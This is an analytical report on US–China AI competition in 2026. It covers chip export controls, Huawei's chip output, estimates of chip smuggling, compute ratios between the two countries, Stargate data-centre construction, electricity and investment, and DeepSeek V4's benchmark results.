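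The new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's analysis. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the department issued the rule while officials were still divided over how to regulate chip sales. After four years of reversals, Chinese companies have little reason to count on any American chip being available next year.

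### What Huawei can make

Huawei sells China's leading AI chips under the name Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider, with 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's output of computing power is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

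Huawei still depends on stockpiled or smuggled HBM for about a third of those 1.5 million chips. About 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory that Chinese factories can make. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, an older model that uses stockpiled and smuggled Korean HBM. Only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use smuggled stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

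Huawei's best chip of 2026 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Assuming that Huawei's Ascend costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, Epoch AI calculates that the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but offers the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for serving a finished model, so Chinese chips are closer to being competitive for serving than for training.

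Huawei also tries to compensate by linking more chips together. It plans to ship systems that join 8,192 Ascends, while a standard Nvidia rack joins 72 processors. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao defends the Nvidia chief executive's warnings about Huawei on these grounds, and thinks Western analysts focus too much on single chips. He has a point about mixture-of-experts models, which can spread their experts over many weak processors. However, Huawei's 8,192 chips can't all exchange data at full speed at the same time, as the 72 in Nvidia's rack can. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows a real workload.

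Its software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. But Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can handle a very large training run, though perhaps at a higher cost than Nvidia's.

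In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei sells chips, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, and its production in 2026 does not support it. Huawei's largest AI data centre with a published estimate, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee.

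### Smuggled and rented chips

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

The most careful public estimate is Epoch AI's: 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI approached the question from both ends of the trade:

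- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went astray. Epoch AI reduced this for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected, and got about 530,000.
- **Chips for sale in China.** Reporters had counted the vendors and learned how much some of them sold. Multiplying the two, and allowing for buyers who used no vendor, gave about 700,000.

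The two results agree fairly well, but both involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling has come to light. Two cases account for most of the alleged total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own inventory found about 86,000 of them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips are in China.

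Trade statistics provide some independent support for claims of chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, note that servers on these routes cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones. They also report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, though much of this difference arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent.

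SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power a little over a million of them. That number is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure is more recent and comes partly from private data that the firm sells.

Renting was simpler and generally legal. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay to use one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese companies rent, but SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which suggests that it was a lot. Nanos and colleagues think gaps remain, noting for example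 that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How much compute each country has

In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang, a writer on China, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. He doesn't explain how he got the figure, but it matches Epoch AI's shares of compute added since 2022, which are 72% for the United States and 10% for China, a ratio of 7.2.

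Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, where TSMC or a partner joins the processor to its memory, so Epoch AI uses customs records to trace where they go next. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the world's compute because its chips are weaker, according to 何's (2026) report from Taipei, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same article puts the United States' share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so its lead was still growing.

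Other estimates range from five to nine:

| Source | US advantage | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | about 5 to 1 | Adding up known clusters of chips |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | about 7 to 1 | Customs records and Chinese production |
| Dan Wang, November 2026 | about 7 to 1 | Not stated |
| Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* | 9 to 1 | Not stated in summary |

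Cluster counts are less reliable for China because Chinese owners publish little about their clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds.

Smuggling alone makes the ratio of American to Chinese computing power quite uncertain. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips add between 290,000 and 1.6 million, for a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. The same study implies a world total of around 22 million, of which the United States had about three-quarters. The United States would then have between six and eleven times as much computing power as China. Using Stanford HAI's lower world total of 17.1 million, it would have about five to nine times as much.

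An H100-equivalent is also a crude unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This ignores memory, networking and software, and leaving out software probably makes China's position look better than it is. National totals understate the computing power Chinese companies use when they rent chips in Malaysia, since those chips do not count as China's.

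### What the compute is used for

The most obvious use of compute is to train a bigger model, or to train the same one sooner. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take Horinger about 43 days if its chips ran at a third of their full speed. Colossus 2 would need three days. Both calculations assume that the whole site trains a single model and that the software works at that scale, which is optimistic for Horinger.

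A company with ten times the compute of another can also run ten times as many experiments in the same time, most of which fail. Parrack argues that this advantage will grow as AI systems do more of the research themselves, because a company with more chips will then be able to run more AI researchers. He makes the same point about AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

Finally, a company needs compute to serve its users. If it is short of chips, it may have to limit usage, raise prices or let others host its model.

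### How many months is a sevenfold advantage worth?

A simple formula estimates how long a country with fewer chips needs to match the leader's current models as methods improve. Suppose the United States has *R* times as much compute as China, and the compute needed for a given capability falls *g*-fold each year. China can match today's American models once the requirement has fallen *R*-fold, which takes

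*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

If *R* is 7 and *g* is 3, the answer is 1.95 / 1.10 = 1.77 years, or about 21 months. If *g* is 13, it is about nine months.

| US advantage (*R*) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 | 21 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| 9 | 24 months | 19 months | 10 months |

A value near 3 comes from research on training. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a summary of Epoch AI's work, reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months, so a sevenfold advantage could be worth between 14 and 39 months. Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold savings a year falls within that range. The figure of 13 is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the price of reaching a given test score falls. Prices also reflect cheaper chips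 and competition between sellers, so 13 is probably too high for training compute.

A bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes China's compute stands still. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If China's compute grew at that rate too, China would gain from both better methods and more chips, and the time would be ln 7 / (ln *g* + ln 2.5). That gives 12 months for *g* = 3 and seven months for *g* = 13. The controls are meant to keep China's compute from growing that fast, and the 21-month figure applies if they stop its growth completely.

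All these calculations also assume that both countries learn of new methods at the same time, devote the same share of their compute to frontier models and get the same work out of each chip. None of these assumptions is quite true. American companies keep many methods secret, which would lengthen the gap, but Chinese companies shorten it by distilling American models.

How compute is divided may matter most. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier developers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project determines how good its model is, so a country with fewer chips can compensate by concentrating them. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%, although those figures are now old.

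Running the formula backwards roughly shows how much these complications matter. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If *g* = 3 and China's compute stands still, a seven-month gap corresponds to a compute advantage of 1.9, far below 7. Chinese developers have therefore stayed much closer than a comparison of national totals would suggest. Neither the 21-month nor the nine-month figure is a forecast of where Chinese models will be.

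### Do the controls protect the lead or help Huawei?

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He said China already has plenty of electricity and researchers and lags meaningfully only in compute. He urged the government not to allow sales of the H200 chip to China, but six days later Trump decided to allow them. Anthropic has since described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies keep their lead and another in which China catches up using American compute.

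Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips that Nvidia would sell them. Chhabra also helped shape the controls as an official in Biden's White House, but the production figures support his argument. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so a sale of that size would have more than doubled China's total computing power at the end of 2025.

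Nvidia argues that the controls hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. It says that if Chinese developers cannot buy its chips, they will buy Huawei's, write their software for those chips and help pay for the next generation. Huawei could then sell complete systems to the rest of the world. Castellano (2026) makes much the same case in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, an article for investors. Nvidia loses billions of dollars in sales when Washington closes the Chinese market, so it has an interest in making this argument.

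There is some evidence for it, particularly in software. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell chips but gets much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, thinks Chinese developers could give Huawei the kind of detailed feedback that made Nvidia's software so good. They have more reason to do that if they can't get Nvidia chips. But Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

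Nvidia's argument is weaker on hardware. More customers would help Huawei if it had spare capacity, but it lacks enough memory and good manufacturing. Restrictions on lithography machines and HBM cause much of that shortage, and selling China more Nvidia chips would not make it worse. The US government could in principle allow chip sales while still restricting chipmaking tools, which would immediately give Chinese developers more compute and keep Huawei's production down. It would also leave fewer chips for American developers. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become the main limit on how fast companies could add compute, so for now Nvidia has little need for Chinese buyers.

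The Chinese government also wants domestically made chips, whatever the United States does. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told Congress that China was trying to develop every layer of AI itself, starting with chips (Chan 2026). China's limits on H20 and H200 imports fit that aim, and removing the American controls now would probably not change it.

The controls seem to have limited China's compute substantially, but the quality of its models less so. That could change by the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. Even then, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

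## Money, electricity and construction

A chip is useful only after someone has paid for it, installed it in a building and connected it to a large, steady supply of electricity. American companies can raise far more money than Chinese ones, while China builds power plants far faster than the United States. Stargate, which OpenAI announced the day after DeepSeek released R1, depends on both money and construction.

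### Stargate after two years

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The Japanese investment group SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, also put in money. The partners said the project would "secure American leadership in AI", but it was not a response to R1, since builders had begun clearing land at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, nearly eight months before the announcement.

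The partners aimed to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that OpenAI had passed this goal. It had done so by signing contracts for that much capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), which added that Stargate had become a catch-all brand for OpenAI's data-centre plans. Two of the ten gigawatts came from a deal with Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* also reported that OpenAI had given up an expansion at Abilene, paused a British project because of energy costs, and dropped one in Norway.

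Abilene is the only purpose-built American site known to be running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks it using satellite images, permits and company statements. The site has eight buildings, each supplying about 103 megawatts to its chips. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November. The site would then hold the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, more computing power than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

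Abilene cost about $31 billion, or 6% of the promised $500 billion, and supplies roughly a tenth of the 10 gigawatts, with almost half of the four years gone. The "immediate" $100 billion was also slow to produce working computers, since the buildings running at the end of 2025 had cost about $8 billion. But the 6% excludes money already spent on unfinished sites, and chips, the most expensive part of a data centre, arrive last.

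Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven of the American sites then planned:

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Power | Completion expected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
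| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | On site, type unknown | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Grid | Unknown |

OpenAI has since added a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*) and a larger one in Ohio. Several executives who ran Stargate left during 2026, some for Meta, and in October OpenAI gave the whole operation to Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

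### Who has the money

Stargate is a small part of American spending on AI. By February 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend between $630 billion and $650 billion on capital projects during the year, according to counts by Fortune (2026) and Brookings. Most of it was for AI. The companies then raised their plans, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, records:

| Planned spending for 2026 | In January | In October |
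|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what the four spent in 2024. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day.

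Stanford's AI Index for 2026 instead measures private investment in AI companies. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts this at $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, which implies about $12.4 billion for China. These figures mainly count money from outside investors and miss two large sources of Chinese funding, although people often quote the ratio to show that China is hopelessly outspent.

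Chinese government funds invested $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year on average, according to Caixin Global's summary of the same index. Investment in recent years was probably well above that average.

The other is what companies spend from their own profits. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than the index records for the whole country. DeepSeek was funded by its parent hedge fund, so the most famous Chinese AI company of 2025 barely appeared in the investment statistics.

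The American figure has the same gap, however, because Amazon's data centres don't count as private investment in this sense either. Amazon plans to spend about 12 times as much in 2026 as Alibaba's yearly average. For the biggest companies, the true ratio is probably closer to 12 than to 23, which is still a large gap. Land, concrete and labour are also cheaper in China, but advanced chips are not, and Chinese companies often cannot buy them legally at any price.

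The funding gap is wider between the specialised AI developers. Moonshot AI raised about $500 million at the end of 2025, and Zhipu raised $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock-market listing. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. The offering was worth more than six times the index's figure for all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025.

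### From empty land to a working data centre

A company with enough money can buy chips fairly quickly if the manufacturer has them. Securing electricity and finishing construction take longer, and a delay in either can leave the chips unused.

1. **Site.** The developer looks for land with access to power, a supply of construction workers and a local government that wants the project. Vantage, which is building the Shackelford site for OpenAI, has 1,200 acres for ten buildings.

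2. **Permits.** The developer needs permission to build, and in most cases an air permit as well if it plans to burn gas. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres for about two months in autumn 2026. It then approved about 5 gigawatts in a single week of November, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*.

3. **Grid connection.** The power company studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, and may have to build new ones. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

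4. **Generation.** At least three of the seven Stargate sites avoid the queue for the grid by generating their own power from gas. The permit for Shackelford allows 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. An earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the site needs.

5. **Transformers.** Long-distance lines carry electricity at high voltage to reduce losses, and transformers bring the voltage down at the site. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order. The International Energy Agency found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Abilene's first two buildings could run from an existing 200-megawatt substation, while workers finished a one-gigawatt substation for the others.

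6. **Cooling.** Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At the new Ohio site, pumps will push coolant past the chips and then outdoors, where fans cool the pipes before the liquid returns, as Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, explains. Such a closed loop saves water but uses more electricity than letting water evaporate. In the Texas heat, Shackelford will need about 2 gigawatts to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment.

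7. **Chips.** Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips to Abilene in June 2025, and the first building was fully running about three months later.

The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and all eight took about 29. Shackelford is slower. Builders started clearing land there in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the first building will be running in August 2027, about 24 months later.

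A rough calculation shows why companies will pay so much to avoid the queue for the grid. If Abilene's owners write off its $31 billion over five years, the site costs them about $520 million a month whether it runs or not. At full size it can draw 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so Abilene would use about 7.4 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $60 each, this electricity would cost about $440 million, less than one month of the buildings and machines. A company that pays double for gas power but starts even two months sooner therefore saves money in the first year.

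By the same calculation, cheap electricity is not much of an advantage by itself. Power would be about 7% of Abilene's yearly cost, so halving its price would save less than 4%. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in arithmetic per dollar is much larger. A country with plentiful power benefits mostly because its data centres don't have to wait for it.

### Two electricity systems

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, roughly 300 a year, while the United States has added about 200, roughly 30 a year. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, and the United States has none.

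These totals exaggerate the difference for data centres, which need power day and night. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, and a solar farm produces far less over a year than it would if it always ran at maximum output. Even if the new Chinese plants averaged only a fifth of their maximum, they would add the equivalent of 60 gigawatts of steady power every year. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, could together draw about 20 gigawatts at full capacity.

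The AI chips in China need much less than that. The country had 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would need 2 to 4 gigawatts at about 1.3 kilowatts each. Even if inefficient chips and cooling double the total, China adds enough steady power in about six weeks to run all of them.

American companies have little electricity to spare. Abilene needs about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, including cooling. Nvidia will sell about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and if three-quarters of them go to the United States, they will need about 20 gigawatts. That is a large part of the roughly 30 gigawatts the country has been adding each year for all purposes, which explains why developers have announced plans for more than 100 gigawatts of their own power plants, according to Thomas's newsletter.

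No one has published a good comparison of how long data centres wait for power in each country. Wang thinks the Chinese state makes sure no data centre goes short of power, which the US government has been unable to do. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more power for the same work, so the subsidy uses China's strength in electricity to make up for its less efficient chips.

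Chinese local governments and companies rushed to build AI data centres and supplied them with power, but MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many were standing unused. This was partly because they were in the wrong places or had the wrong equipment for what customers wanted.

### Local votes against data centres

Americans increasingly dislike having data centres nearby. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

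On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards.

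Two days later, OpenAI made new promises about its data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It was already trying to win over residents in Georgia that July. OpenAI also says that the cooling system at Abilene, once filled, will use about as much water each year as four average households. If so, the complaint about water is weak for the newest designs. Complaints about electricity bills and gas fumes are harder to answer, and a closed cooling loop makes both problems slightly worse.

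The votes are unlikely to affect American computing power in 2027, because the companies already have permits for most of what they will open by then. Hinojosa has said that she cannot stop projects with permits. Texas data centres now have permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas, and Thomas expects the state to approve another four to eight gigawatts before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. The threat of a pause may speed up approvals. The effect could be larger from 2028, especially if more states follow. Companies can move to places more willing to approve them, as they have done before, but each move takes time, and those places may not have spare power.

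Chinese towns have no comparable way to vote against a data centre, which helps China build them. But a company that meets opposition in one American county may lose only months by moving to another that is willing to host it.

### How revenue pays for compute

OpenAI calls its business a "flywheel" in which more compute makes better models, better models attract more users, and revenue from those users pays for more compute. If this works, a company or country that gets ahead will tend to stay ahead.

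Epoch AI found that growth in revenue and funding had allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to add compute faster than the world as a whole. By the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute. In a memo to investors, described by Quartz (2026), OpenAI said that its capacity had tripled in a year to 1.9 gigawatts and that it expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. It put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and argued that Anthropic would fall further behind. OpenAI was trying to attract money at the time. Seven months later, investors paid record sums for shares in Anthropic, so they evidently did not consider capacity decisive.

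Wang adds that high revenue attracts researchers, many of them from China, who come for the salaries and the chance to work with more compute. Chinese companies earn far less from AI, so their loop is much weaker.

Rivals with cheaper models could break the loop in which revenue pays for compute and compute brings in more revenue. As an invented example, suppose an AI company spends 80 cents of every dollar it earns on compute, and each dollar of compute brings in $1.50 of revenue the next year. Its revenue grows by 20% a year, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If free or cheap models force it to cut its prices by a third, each dollar of compute brings in only $1, and revenue shrinks by 20% a year. To keep revenue level, the company would have to sell 25% more work from the same chips. A moderate fall in prices can therefore turn fast growth into decline, even if the company still has the best model.

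Chinese developers are supplying cheap models. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models, so the failure of one or two would make little difference. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first models in 2025. Within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between models. A model from the delivery company Meituan reached the top three there within weeks.

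OpenRouter's figures overstate the threat because its users are unusually willing to switch. Large companies mostly buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. The difference in revenue also shows that many customers still pay for the better model, at least where mistakes are expensive. A long price war would hurt Chinese developers too. They also have to pay for compute, and those that rely on distilling American models would have less to copy if American companies could no longer afford to build them.

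The loop is more fragile where the money comes in, because revenue from AI does not yet pay for all this construction. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of it from older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and software. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that investors are watching for returns. At the end of October, worries about five companies' plans to spend $828 billion helped take $1 trillion off the value of technology shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

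OpenAI depends on other companies' money for its Ohio site. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own it, with a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. If OpenAI drops out and nobody else wants the site, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover losses of up to $105 billion. Nvidia will also supply the site's chips, so it is guaranteeing its own customer's lease. This is sensible if demand keeps growing, but if cheap models reduced American revenue, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantee at the same time.

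### Could China's building strength matter later?

Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run. He thought that once it could make or buy enough chips, it would have almost every other advantage, including electricity, researchers and a government that pushed AI into every industry. He has changed his mind over the past year. The gap in compute is still widening, and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese founders also have to fear their government, and they work in a weak economy.

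The power figures support his new view for the next few years. All of China's AI chips need only a few gigawatts, so another hundred gigawatts of power plants would barely help its AI developers. In the optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and that year's output would need perhaps 30 to 50 gigawatts if Huawei's chips still used twice as much power as an H100. China could supply that and few other countries could, so its ability to build power plants would matter a great deal if Huawei managed to make that many chips.

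Better chips also use less power for the same amount of computing. Abilene's Blackwell chips need about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, before cooling, while the newer Nvidia chips that Epoch AI expects at Shackelford would need about 0.4. American companies can therefore get about twice as much computing from each megawatt by waiting for the next generation, an option Chinese companies don't have. If demand grows faster than efficiency, electricity could still hold American developers back before Huawei catches up.

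In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. That cut is far too small to erase a sevenfold lead in compute. But if similar delays spread to the sites due in 2028 while Chinese factories learned to make memory and chips in quantity, Wang's earlier view would look much more plausible than it does now.

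## DeepSeek V4, April 2026: how the gap is measured

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, its first new design since the one behind R1. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 level with American models about two months old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had just reported a 2.7% American lead and described the gap as "effectively closed". A week after V4 came out, CAISI put it eight months behind American AI. All three figures come from real measurements, but they measure different things, and the 2.7% isn't about V4.

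V4 did not cause a panic like the one in January 2025. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Council fellow Chris McGuire called the reaction "more muted" and thought the model was consistent with existing estimates of a seven-month American lead.

### What DeepSeek released

V4 comes in two sizes, both with open weights. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, Pro's training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times V3's total. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Pro and a speculative one nearly seven times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.

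V4's main technical advance is in handling long texts. It can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several novels. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so each token takes more computation as the text grows. V4 merges groups of earlier tokens into single compressed entries. Some of its layers then compare the new token with only the most relevant entries, while others compress the text much more heavily and compare the new token with every entry. With a million tokens of text, Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10% of the memory for storing the earlier text.

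For post-training, DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, coding and agent work (many-step tasks that use software tools). It trained them with R1's method of comparing a group of answers to the same question. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Nobody objects to DeepSeek distilling its own models in this way, but the White House and the leading American developers accuse Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of also distilling American ones. US officials also say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. McGuire points out that the V4 paper doesn't name the chips DeepSeek used, although the V3 paper did.

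### DeepSeek's own scores

DeepSeek compared V4 Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, with three American models released seven to 11 weeks earlier. These are some of the results, in percentages except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 3,206 | – | 3,168 | 3,052 |
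| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |

V4 leads in contest programming and ties on software repair. It trails on most other tests, by a wide margin in the hardest mathematics. CAISI summarized DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it two months behind.

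DeepSeek's written assessment was more modest. It said that V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it put DeepSeek's lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* called this framing unusual, since companies normally pick comparisons they win. In an internal test of agent work, V4 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which were then nearly seven and exactly five months old. DeepSeek's assessment is therefore close to what outsiders found, and people who reported that V4 had caught up were relying on the table.

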